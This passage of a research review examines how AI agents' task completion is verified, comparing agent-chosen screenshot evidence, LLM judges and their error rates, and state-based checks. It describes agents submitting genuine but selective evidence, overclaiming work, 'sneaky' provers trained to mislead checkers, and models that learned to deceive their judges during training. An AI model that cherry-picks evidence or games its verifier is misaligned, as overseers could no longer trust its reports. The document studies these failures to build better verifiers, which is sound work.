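|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 5.07% | 20.28% | 23.91% | 31.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.32% | 20.28% | 30.15% | 30.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.14% | 19.56% | 26.81% | 36.23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.12% | 22.46% | 28.98% | 34.78% |

Qwen3-8B improved from 14 tasks to 50, a gain of 26 percentage points. Much of this gain came from practice with phone apps, since fine-tuning on the same 726 tasks without any evidence brought the model to 19.56%. The full method added about 17 points more, 7 with the new demonstrations and 9 with reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning added less than one point.

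Even the 17 points may not all be due to evidence. The two sets of demonstrations differ in other ways, because the researchers replaced the original responses with new ones from the two larger models. They also didn't run the same reinforcement learning with a verifier that read whole trajectories or inspected the final state. The experiment shows that agents can learn from a verifier that receives only the evidence they choose, but not that they learn better from it than from those other verifiers.

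The test scores came from another LLM judge, GLM4, which read the full trajectories, so an agent couldn't raise its score just by selecting evidence well. AndroidLab also has rule-based checks, but the researchers avoided them because they take so much manual work to write. *SmartSnap* gives no false acceptance rate for either judge and reports no test, in its main results or appendices, of whether an agent could pass by selecting misleading evidence. The average training reward rose steadily, which could reflect better work, more persuasive selections or both.

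Submissions settled at about 1.5 pieces of evidence on average. For example, an agent that recorded an expense submitted the screens where it had filled in the amount, date and category, and its last screen. An agent that turned on a phone's dark theme submitted only the screen with the switch on. LLaMA3.1-8B learned to submit only its last screen, which the researchers consider weak proof because an agent may fill in a table correctly and then return to the home page.

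### What genuine evidence can leave out

Suppose the agent handling the subscriptions cancels the video plan, and the merchant's site then offers a free month. The agent accepts by mistake, which restores the plan. It can still submit the earlier screen, which shows the plan marked "cancelled". The screen is genuine, and the verifier can't apply the rule about trusting the later of two screens because it has only one.

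The music plan causes a different problem. The verifier must assume that anything not shown did not happen, which counts against the agent when a required step is missing from the evidence but helps it when a forbidden step is missing. If no screen shows the agent cancelling the music plan, the verifier assumes that it didn't. The verifier must also demand proof of every requirement, which leads to the opposite verdict, so a careful judge might still reject the claim.

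A page that lists both plans helps only if the agent captures it at the right time. The table shows which agents could submit each screen, assuming both plans were active at the start.

| Screen | Cancelled nothing | Cancelled the video plan, then restored it | Cancelled the video plan, then the music plan | Did the task properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cancellation dialog, before the click | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
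| The video plan marked "cancelled" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both plans, just after the video plan was cancelled | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both plans, after the agent's last change | No | No | No | Yes |

The dialog proves nothing because every agent can submit it. The final account page rules out all three failures, but only if the verifier knows that the agent changed nothing afterwards. The verifier can tell from a pair's number when the agent saw the page, but not what the agent did next. The software around the agent could solve this by capturing the account page after the agent stops.

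Extra actions can also give an agent more chances of a lucky result. Suppose broken code passes an unreliable test one time in five. An agent that runs the test ten times has about an 89% chance of at least one pass. It can then submit that pass and leave out the failures, and the conciseness principle gives it a reason to do so.

### When missing evidence counts against the agent

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which sellers can hide facts but can't lie about them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who knows how many apples are in each box, up to a maximum of 100. If the label promises at least six, buyers can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the label is blank, they assume the box is empty. The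 seller expects this reasoning, so even a monopolist does best to disclose the exact number.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. In equilibrium, buyers suspect that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything that bears on their decision.

The verifier in *SmartSnap* applies some of this scepticism. If the evidence doesn't show that the agent cancelled the plan, the verifier counts the plan as not cancelled, which gives an agent that did cancel it a reason to show the cancellation. But the economists' argument depends on conditions that AI agents often don't meet.

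One condition is that buyers know the seller could have proved good quality. An agent, however, may have done the work and still have no proof. Suppose 60 of 100 agents cancel the plan, but the merchant sends 12 of them no confirmation and locks them out of the account page. The 40 that didn't cancel have nothing to submit either, so the verifier can't tell which of the 52 agents without evidence did the work. If it rejects all 52, it wrongly rejects 12 of the 60 that canceled, a false rejection rate of 20%.

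Buyers must also be able to detect withholding. Milgrom points out that this amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests a model in which buyers don't know how many pieces of data the salesman has, but doesn't develop it. That model would fit the agent with the unreliable test, because the verifier doesn't know whether the agent ran the test once or ten times to get a single pass.

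The argument also changes when the buyer can take in only a few facts. In Milgrom's model, the salesman has N pieces of data but can report only k of them. In one equilibrium, he reports the k most favourable, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. *SmartSnap* puts the agent in much the same position by setting a limit of three pairs.

The *StructAgent* spreadsheet, with only eight of its 21 host cities filled in, shows why the limit matters. Suppose each piece of evidence showed one cell. With no limit, the agent could show at most eight filled cells, and a sceptical verifier would conclude that the other 13 were empty. With a limit of three, this agent could submit the same evidence as one that had filled all 21 cells, so the verifier would have to accept both or reject both. If the verifier picked the three cells at random instead, the finished spreadsheet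 would always pass, and the one with eight cities would pass only about 4% of the time.

Screens from a trajectory also differ from the data in Milgrom's model with a limit. Each piece of data in that model is a separate indication of quality, so an unfavourable piece lowers the buyer's estimate but doesn't make the favourable ones false. In a trajectory, a later screen can show that everything in the earlier ones has been undone. A verifier that assumes the worst about missing screens would therefore have to reject almost every selection that doesn't include the final state.

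Grossman also considers quality that a seller cannot easily prove, such as how well a car is built. The buyer can see later whether the car breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay if it does. In his model, buyers take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them, so the seller offers a full one. An agent's operator could similarly promise to compensate the customer if she finds her music plan cancelled. This would cover failures that the agent left out of its evidence. However, Grossman assumes that buyers can't cause the breakdown themselves, whereas the customer could cancel the plan herself and then ask for the money.

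### Evidence that only some agents can produce

The table of screens illustrates a more general problem, in which what an agent can submit depends on what it has done. Green and Laffont (1986) study this problem between principals and agents in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*. Ball and Kattwinkel give the everyday example of online sellers who ask for a student ID or a company email address before granting a special offer.

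When agents can report anything, economists rely on the revelation principle, which holds that whatever a principal can achieve with a complicated scheme, it can also achieve with one in which agents do best by reporting the truth. Green and Laffont identify the conditions under which the principle still holds when an agent's true situation limits what it can report. In *Implementation with partial verification*, Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest that these conditions may be too restrictive, and they study schemes that don't require truthful reports.

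A scheme can pay the right agents without getting the truth from all of them. Suppose three agents are asked to review a set of files. One reads nothing, another reads the second half, and a third reads them all. The principal is willing to pay for half a review or a full one. To claim half a review, an agent must submit the list of files, which all three can obtain. To claim a full review, it must quote the last file, which only the second and third can do. If the principal pays only for claims of a full review, it can pay the second and third agents without paying the first, but the second must overstate its work to be paid.

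If the principal pays for both claims, the agent that read nothing claims half a review and gets paid. If it pays only for full reviews, the right agents get paid, but the second agent has to overclaim to get its payment, and training under that scheme would reinforce the overclaim. The principal can avoid this by asking for better proof of the smaller claim, such as a quotation from a file in the middle of the half the agent says it read.

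### Training against a dishonest opponent

A developer can test whether an agent could fool a verifier by training one to try. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* to make written solutions more legible, meaning clear and easy to check. Their method, which builds on an earlier game by Anil and colleagues, repeatedly trains three kinds of model. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

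During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, so the clearer solutions helped human checkers as well as the small verifier. But they judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. The method had also produced a model that was better at misleading people, and a developer would have to keep that model out of use.

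A developer could adapt the game to agent-chosen evidence by training a sneaky agent to fail its task and then submit genuine screens that the verifier accepts. The share of the agent's submissions that the verifier accepted would be a false acceptance rate for misleading selections, which *SmartSnap* does not measure. The developer could then train the verifier on the submissions it wrongly accepted. This would require another way to tell which attempts had failed, such as AndroidLab's rule-based checks.

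This training would probably help less with screens than with written solutions. A wrong solution usually contains its error, so a better verifier could find it. But training can't let a verifier see the free month that the agent accepted after its last submitted screen. The verifier could only learn to reject selections that don't rule out such a mistake, even when the agent did the task.

Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate, an effect called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models. A solver, which receives no further training, finds the answer, and a translator learns to turn the solution into a form that a verifier can check. In theory, at the game's equilibria, the translator is faithful to the original solution and its output can be checked. In the experiments,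 training was stable and legibility could improve without reducing accuracy. The improvement was qualitative, though, and the paper leaves measuring it with human checkers to future work. It also suggests that the tax may have arisen in part because earlier provers wrote their proofs without reasoning first.

*SmartSnap* argues nearly the opposite: the same model should do both jobs, because an agent that has to look for evidence understands the task better. Its models completed more tasks after fine-tuning with evidence than without it, but the new demonstrations could also explain the improvement. The two papers study different kinds of work, so neither result refutes the other.

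Separating the two jobs would also let a developer choose evidence with a second model that doesn't share the agent's incentive to pass. The developer could give that model the trajectory and reward it for finding evidence both for and against the completion claim. But the model would have to read the whole trajectory, which letting the agent choose the evidence was meant to make unnecessary, and it could create new evidence only if it could also operate the app.

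### Which tasks suit agent-chosen evidence?

Agent-chosen evidence works best for tasks whose result fits on one or two screens that the agent can reach only by succeeding. Turning on a dark theme, setting an alarm and adding a contact are good examples, provided that the last screen comes after the agent's last change. On AndroidLab's phone-settings tasks, LLaMA3.1-8B rose from 8% to 48% after training, but it stayed at zero on the navigation app. Ease of proof may not explain the difference, since settings tasks also made up 31% of the training set, and *SmartSnap* suggests that its models may have known too little about navigation.

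If a task has many similar parts, such as the 21 host cities, the agent can still gather the evidence, but the verifier should choose which parts to see. Random checks work less well when a single error matters. If only one of the 21 cities were missing, checking three cells at random would find the gap one time in seven.

Three screens can't prove that an agent read every file in a collection, never lied to the merchant, or left the rest of an account unchanged. The verifier needs the complete trajectory to check the first two and needs to inspect the account to check the third. On the subscription task, the agent could submit the pair that shows it cancelled the video plan, and the verifier could look up the current status of both plans.

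## How reliably can a model judge what an agent submits?

*SmartSnap* used one language model to reward its agents and another to score them, but gave no error rate for either. Other researchers have compared such judges with people and found that the best now accept very few failed runs but reject many successful ones. Most of these measurements come from agents that had not been trained against the judge, so they probably overstate the judges' reliability.

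### What the judge reads

An LLM judge is an ordinary language model whose prompt contains the task, part of the agent's trajectory, and instructions for reaching a verdict and explaining it. A long run can contain hundreds of screenshots, so the judge's designer has to choose what to leave out. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare their own judge, the Universal Verifier, with two older judges for web-browsing agents.

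| Judge | Original model | Screenshots | Action log | Agent's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | All, or the last 30 of a long run | No | Yes |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | Those it rates most relevant to the task | Yes | No |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | Those it rates most relevant to each requirement | Yes | Yes |

WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because the agent may have made it up. But when the task is to find information, the answer is the result, and a judge can't tell whether it is right without seeing it.

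Judges also do better when they see the whole run. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a judge that graded each step separately wrongly passed 188 requirements, compared with 79 for a judge that read the full run. But more images don't always help. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 runs by phone agents. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% with 192 blurry ones.

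### How researchers score a judge

Researchers find a judge's error rates by having people label the same runs. The simplest measure is the share of runs on which the judge and the people agree, but this can mislead when most runs have the same label. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, one judge assessed the simulated users and agreed with a human on 77 of 100 cases. The human passed 90 of the 100, so a judge that passed every case would have agreed on 90.

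Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side assigns a pass. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. In the earlier example of 100 runs, the verifier accepts 54 of 60 completed runs and 10 of 40 failed ones. It is right 84% of the time and chance would give 52.8%, so kappa is about 0.66. The judge of simulated users had a kappa of only 0.14. GPT-5, which Advani used as a second annotator in his study of false success, reached 0.71, with 83.5% agreement.

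The human labels contain mistakes too. In the phone-agent study, pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs before they discussed their differences.

### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset and colleagues designed their judge, the Universal Verifier, around four principles. The first is that a judge needs specific requirements that don't overlap. The Universal Verifier writes a rubric, or scored list of requirements, from the task alone before it receives the agent's run. When an earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in one step, it tended to include requirements that the agent had already met.

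Early rubrics also contained requirements that nobody had asked for. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket prices and web links, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With the improved rubric, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

The rubric also shouldn't deduct points twice for the same mistake. Another agent had to report the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest last name, and it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the wrong name, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth.

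The second principle is to score the process and the outcome separately. The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, leaving out requirements that turn out not to apply. The outcome is pass or fail, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The agent that chose Timberlake keeps part of its process score but fails on outcome.

Third, the process score should count only failures that the agent could have avoided. Suppose the merchant's site requires a password that the customer never supplied. An agent that clearly reports this can get full marks for process, although the outcome is still a failure, while an agent that gives up after one failed attempt loses points. A developer could use the process score to reward agents for admitting failure, provided that the screenshots show a real obstacle.

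The last principle is to consider every screenshot. The verifier rates how relevant each one is to each requirement, then examines the most relevant ones for each requirement, so it can find a change that was visible only briefly in the middle of a run. This takes a lot of computing. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three requirements needed 65 calls to a model.

A separate step checks for side effects that no rubric could list in advance. One agent was asked only to compare delivery times for a car part but put the part in the shopping cart, and the verifier detected this. The same step could detect that an agent had cancelled the music plan, if a screenshot showed the cancellation.

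### How often the judges were wrong

To test the judges, Rosset and colleagues released CUAVerifierBench, which contains two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web-browsing agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs. Outside annotators, managed by the company Browserbase, labelled another 106, with at least two people per run. The table compares each judge's verdicts on outcome with the human labels.

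| Judge and model | False acceptance, in-house set | False rejection, in-house set | Kappa, in-house set | False acceptance, outside set | False rejection, outside set | Kappa, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
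| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier has by far the lowest false acceptance rates, but it rejects almost a third of the good work.

The 1% false acceptance rate is probably too optimistic. The error rates imply that only about 59 of the 140 runs had failed, and even a judge that rejected all 59 could have an actual false acceptance rate of up to about 5%. The verifier's designer also refined it on the same 140 runs, which can make a judge look better than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the small set it was tuned on, but on only 51.9% of the full set.

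The outside set has a different problem. Its annotators first labelled the runs without the Universal Verifier's verdict, then gave their final labels after seeing it. Against the first labels, the verifier's false acceptance rate was still low, at 5%, but it rejected 62% of the runs that people had passed, and its agreement with them had a kappa of 0.39. Two annotators who hadn't seen the verdict agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.57. Rosset and colleagues claim that their verifier agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other, but on outcomes this is true only for the later labels.

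Of the 34 labels that changed after the annotators saw the judge's verdict, 31 went from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. For example, one annotator had passed an agent that found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. The later labels are therefore probably more accurate, but less independent of the judge.

Other judges also make few false acceptances. The strictest one in *MM-ToolSandBox* passed 2 of 56 failed runs. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a training environment for computer-use agents, people re-scored 480 runs that the judge had accepted and found 475 full successes, five partial ones and no outright failures. That judge also rejected good work less often than the Universal Verifier did, since only 5.2% of a sample of its rejected runs were full successes.

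### A better model or a better design?

Rosset and colleagues ran the older judges on GPT-5.2 to test whether their own judge, the Universal Verifier, was better only because it used a newer model. As the table shows, the older judges then accepted far fewer failures but rejected more good work. WebJudge's kappa on the in-house set fell from 0.44 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design.

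Their other tests suggest that the model also matters a great deal. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of failed runs in the in-house set, not much better than the WebVoyager judge's 45% with the same model. With o4-mini, it accepted 15%, compared with WebJudge's 22%. The design improved kappa with every model, but the false acceptance rate came close to zero only with newer models.

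Wang and colleagues found that elaborate judge designs often don't help on phone tasks. Across six judging methods and five models, accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and the highest score came from a simple judge that read the actions and a sample of screenshots. With the two weakest methods excluded, the choice of model explained most of the remaining differences. They didn't test the Universal Verifier, so it may be an exception.

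On the runs that nearly every method misjudged, GPT-5-mini mostly rejected successful runs, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B mostly accepted failed ones, for example by overlooking that the user had asked for the *nearest* car park.

An expert took three weeks and 32 experiments to build a good judge. Rosset and colleagues then gave the same job to an AI agent, Claude Code, providing the program code and the design principles but none of the roughly 2,000 lines of prompts. In about a day, the agent's judge reached a kappa of around 0.55, which the researchers put at about 70% of the expert's result. The agent mostly fixed the judge's mistakes one by one, while the expert had used such mistakes to work out general rules, such as separating minor issues from critical failures.

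When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts instead, it improved on them. But its gains are hard to measure because kappa varied from 0.64 to 0.71 between runs with identical prompts.

### What the errors cost

A principal that pays for every accepted submission needs to know how much of its money goes to undone work. This depends on the agents as well as the judge. If s is the share of submissions that are sound, t the share of good work the judge accepts and f its false acceptance rate, the share of payments that goes to undone work is

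(1 − s)f / (st + (1 − s)f)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good work and 22% of undone work, and the principal pays 10 for each accepted submission. If 60 of 100 submissions are good, the principal pays about 540 for good work and 88 for undone work, so 14% of its money is wasted. If only 20 are good, it pays about 180 for good work and 176 for undone work, and 49% is wasted.

WebJudge has a 22% false acceptance rate on the in-house set, but it accepts only 67% of good work there. The table uses the measured rates.

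| Judge | Undone work's share of payments, 60% sound | Undone work's share of payments, 20% sound |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o, in-house set | 28% | 70% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini, in-house set | 18% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier, in-house set | 1% | 6% |
| Universal Verifier, outside set | 7% | 32% |

Even a false acceptance rate of 8% lets through many bad submissions when most submissions are bad. Fewer than a fifth of the runs in the outside set succeeded, according to the annotators' final labels, so the last column is realistic for a weak agent on hard tasks.

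The error rates also affect whether agents do the work at all. In the running example, the pay is 10 and skipping the work saves 3.5. If the principal checks every claim and asks for no bond, t − f must be at least 0.35 for doing the work to be as profitable as a false claim. On the in-house set, t − f is 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge, so a false claim would still be more profitable. It is 0.45 for WebJudge and 0.67 for the Universal Verifier. But the Universal Verifier's strictness reduces what honest agents earn. Doing the work costs 4, and the running example's verifier accepts 95% of good work, so an honest agent earns 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 per task on average. With the Universal Verifier, which accepts only 68%, it would earn 6.8 − 4 = 2.8, about half as much.

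### Do more judges help?

A principal could ask three judges and accept a submission if at least two of them pass it. If each has a false acceptance rate of 25% and they err independently, the combined rate is

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 15.6%

If all three judges make exactly the same mistakes, the rate stays at 25%. Voting can make errors more common if each judge is wrong more than half the time. Three independent judges that each accept 60% of failed runs, as the WebVoyager judge did on the outside set, would accept about 65% by majority vote.

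Real judges share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The effective number of independent votes among n judges with an average error correlation ρ is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

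so these three judges provided about 1.4 independent votes. As an illustration, suppose that three judges with a false acceptance rate of 25% share a single verdict 56% of the time and otherwise vote independently, which gives the same correlation. Two-of-three voting would then lower the rate only to about 21%.

Using models from more companies doesn't solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their nine votes were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Neither study used agents' runs, where judges' errors may be correlated to a different degree.

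The three votes in *SmartSnap* all come from the same model, so combining them evens out random variation in its answers but doesn't correct the mistakes it makes every time.

A principal can still use disagreement between judges to choose which runs a person should review. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) had models from two companies label 150 runs independently. People then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and a random sample of 30 on which they agreed. The sample matters because reviewing only the disagreements would miss any mistake that both models made.

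### Separating what the agent says from what it shows

A trajectory contains the agent's commentary alongside the screens and tool outputs. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) finds that an agent's stated reasoning can mislead judges that rely on it. A judge should therefore check each of the agent's statements against what the environment returned. The program that builds the prompt can help by separating the agent's commentary from the environment's output, so that the judge doesn't mistake a sentence such as "the plan is now cancelled" for text from the merchant's page.

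The Universal Verifier checks for invented claims by scoring each run twice, first from the agent's text and actions alone and then with the screenshots. A difference between the scores may point to an invented claim, and if a claim conflicts with a screenshot, the screenshot takes precedence. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened showed 2.8%.

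Sometimes the evidence for a claim is that something is missing. The Universal Verifier accepts a report that a business has no online booking if the agent's screenshots show no sign of one and common knowledge doesn't contradict it. But it fails an agent that names the top hockey team in a conference after looking at only one of the conference's two divisions. *SmartSnap* treats anything not shown as not having happened. This stricter rule is safer when the agent picks the evidence, because the judge can't tell which other pages the agent saw.

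These precautions stop a judge from confusing words with observations, but they don't help when a screen looks right and isn't. Wang and colleagues examined the errors of two models and found that judging by superficial resemblance was a common reason for false acceptances by both.

### Should the judge that trains a model also grade it?

Developers use LLM judges in training because checking scripts are narrow and human review is slow. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates the steps of computer-use agents, notes the high cost of having people review runs that may last hundreds of steps. A judge needs only a task description and a record of the run. Rosset and colleagues applied their judge to 2,957 runs on three benchmarks, far more than the 246 they had human labels for.

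Wang and colleagues trained the same phone agent with four sources of reward and then tested it with AndroidWorld's rule-based checker.

| Source of reward | Accuracy of the reward | Best success rate on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen judge | 88.8% | 39.9% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents. The last two judges were equally accurate, but Qwen made more false acceptances, and the agent trained with it did slightly worse. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since accepting a false claim reinforces the behaviour that led to it. However, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, so the evidence that false acceptances made the difference is weak.

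The checker was also one of the reward sources, so it may have favoured the agent trained on it. But it was an independent test for the agents trained with LLM judges. If a developer trains and then grades a model with the same judge, a rising score could mean that the model's work has improved or that the model has become better at getting work past the judge.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained chat models with small judges and graded them with a larger one. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, their scores kept rising while the larger judge's scores began to fall, so anyone who looked only at the small judges' scores would have seen steady progress.

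A separate judge may not be enough, though. When the small judges did reason first, the larger judge also gave higher scores, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the models had learned to deceive both kinds of judge. The larger judge wasn't fully independent, because it had supplied the examples that taught the small ones to judge.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about answers to school maths problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all the judges had to agree. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could do so, it got most answers right, and the gap between the shares accepted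 and correct was much smaller because there were few wrong answers left to accept.

When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 72%. The Universal Verifier does part of this by writing its requirements before it sees the run. For some tasks, such as finding the price of the cheapest flight, a judge could also work out the answer itself. But it can't tell from the task alone whether the customer's video plan is still active, so it has to open the account to check that independently of the agent.

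## What changes when the verifier inspects the result itself?

A verifier with access to the merchant's records can look up whether the customer's video plan is still active, while a judge that reads only a trajectory has to infer it. In a state check, the verifier runs a test, queries a database or opens a file after the agent has stopped. It bases its verdict on whether the result matches what the task required, regardless of the agent's closing message.

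For the subscription task, the verifier could read the account before the agent starts and again after it stops, and pass the run only if

video before = active, video after = cancelled, music after = music before

The first condition rules out a cancellation the customer had already made. The verifier doesn't need a record of which buttons the agent pressed, but somebody still has to choose the right conditions to check.

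### Reading application data instead of screenshots

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 tasks for 33 desktop applications, along with programs that check the results by reading each application's own data. To check a spreadsheet, for example, a program can read a cell's contents through the office software. Tasks have an average of 6.9 checks each.

The researchers compared human verdicts on 120 finished runs with those of the programs and of an LLM judge that used the same checklists. The programs agreed with the human verdicts on 113 runs (94%), and the judge agreed on 95 (79%). The judge chose which screenshots to examine and could ask for more, but it missed mistakes that look tiny on a screen, such as two words typed into one cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

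The programs needed a lot of debugging to reach this accuracy. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and found 159 where the programs disagreed with an LLM evaluator. They traced 76 of these to faults in the checks and repaired 68. On the 120 runs that people had graded, the programs agreed with them 85.2% of the time before the repairs and 94.1% afterwards. Without the repairs, the programs would have agreed with people only about six percentage points more often than the judge did. Comparing the programs with an LLM evaluator also can't reveal mistakes that both make.

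The comparison covers only tasks that suit state checks. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks because a program couldn't reliably check every condition, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. A person or a model still has to look at the picture for tasks like these.

*OpenComputer* sets the reward equal to the share of checks that pass, so an agent can get partial credit for doing nothing. If the subscription task had one check for each plan, an agent that did nothing would score 0.5, because the music plan would still be active. To avoid this, the principal can give the reward only when every check passes, or give no credit for conditions that already held at the start.

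### How Agent-as-a-Verifier builds its checks

Writing checking programs for every application takes time. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Yuxuan Sun and colleagues have language models devise checks for each finished run. Six model roles propose, run and review the checks, but an ordinary program computes the verdict, so no model can simply declare a pass. The process has five steps:

1. An extractor breaks the agent's run into claims and records which claims depend on others. It does this before any check has run, so the results can't influence the list.
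2. A compiler writes the acceptance conditions. It sees the task and information about the environment before the run, but not the agent's account or the delivered result.
3. A critic looks for a situation in which every condition holds although the task isn't done, and for one in which the task is done although a condition fails. The compiler then repairs the conditions.
4. For each condition, one model proposes a check, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the check was adequate and properly carried out.
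5. The program combines the results into a verdict.

The compiler doesn't use the agent's report because the agent might have replaced the task with an easier one. For example, an agent asked to repair a program may report that all the provided tests pass. If the compiler used this report, it might treat passing those tests as the goal, even if they don't cover the fault.

Suppose the compiler's only condition for the subscription task is that the video plan is inactive. The critic could object that an account where the agent cancelled both plans would also meet that condition. If the compiler also required a confirmation email, the critic could object that some merchants don't send one. If the critic's objection still stands after the last round, the claim stays unverified.

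| Verdict | What the checks found |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every condition holds, with conclusive evidence, some of it from the final state |
| Supported | Every condition holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Every condition that the verifier could check holds, but it couldn't check them all |
| Unverified | A check failed to run properly, or all the evidence comes from the log |
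| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a mandatory condition does not hold |

The verifier can call a run supported on limited evidence, such as a careful reading of the code, but needs stronger proof to reject it outright.

### Did inspecting the result help?

Yuxuan Sun and colleagues used their verifier to choose the best of five recorded runs on each of 89 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five runs passed the benchmark's tests on 50 tasks, and all five failed on three, so the choice mattered only on the other 36. The researchers compared their verifier with LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores runs from their transcripts. The last row of the table shows the calculated result for a hypothetical verifier that gives every run the same verdict.

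| Verifier | Credited on the 36 decisive tasks | Credited on all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, same model | 24 | 74 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, its developers' best published setup | about 28 | about 78 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 30 | 80 |
| Same verdict for every run | 36 | 86 |

The imaginary verifier gets the highest score because the researchers counted a task as a success if any of the runs tied for first place had passed the benchmark. If three runs tie as "verified" and only one is good, the verifier gets full credit, but a principal who picked one of the three at random would get good work only a third of the time.

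Agent-as-a-Verifier probably benefits more from ties than LLM-as-a-Verifier, because it sorts runs into five verdicts while LLM-as-a-Verifier gives numerical scores. Those scores were close together, with 139 of 180 between 0.45 and 0.55, but they still rank the runs. The paper's main text breaks ties by the number of advisory conditions that a run violates, while an appendix uses the share of acceptance conditions that the verifier confirmed. These two rules could leave different runs tied for first place.

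The six-task lead over the same-model judge is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many successes depended on ties. A fairer score would give a third of a point for a three-way tie in which only one run was good. The lead over the best published setup is only about two tasks.

### A run that passed the benchmark but failed the task

In one case, Agent-as-a-Verifier rejected a run that the benchmark had given full marks. The agent had to write code that finds the largest-magnitude eigenvalue λ of a matrix A and a matching eigenvector v faster than the NumPy library. The answers had to satisfy Av = λv to within a small tolerance.

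The agent wrote a shortcut for matrices with two rows and two columns:

A = [[a, b], [c, d]], v = [b, λ − a]

The formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer stores only about 16 significant digits. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one where a is about −5.4 × 10²³ and λ differs from a by less than 1. Near that value, the numbers a computer can store are about 67 million apart, so λ − a came out as exactly zero. The second entry of Av was then 0.53, while the second entry of λv was 0. NumPy's routine handled the same matrix correctly.

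The benchmark's two correctness tests had missed the fault because both used the same random matrix for each size. Its speed test generated another 100 matrices per size but never checked the answers.

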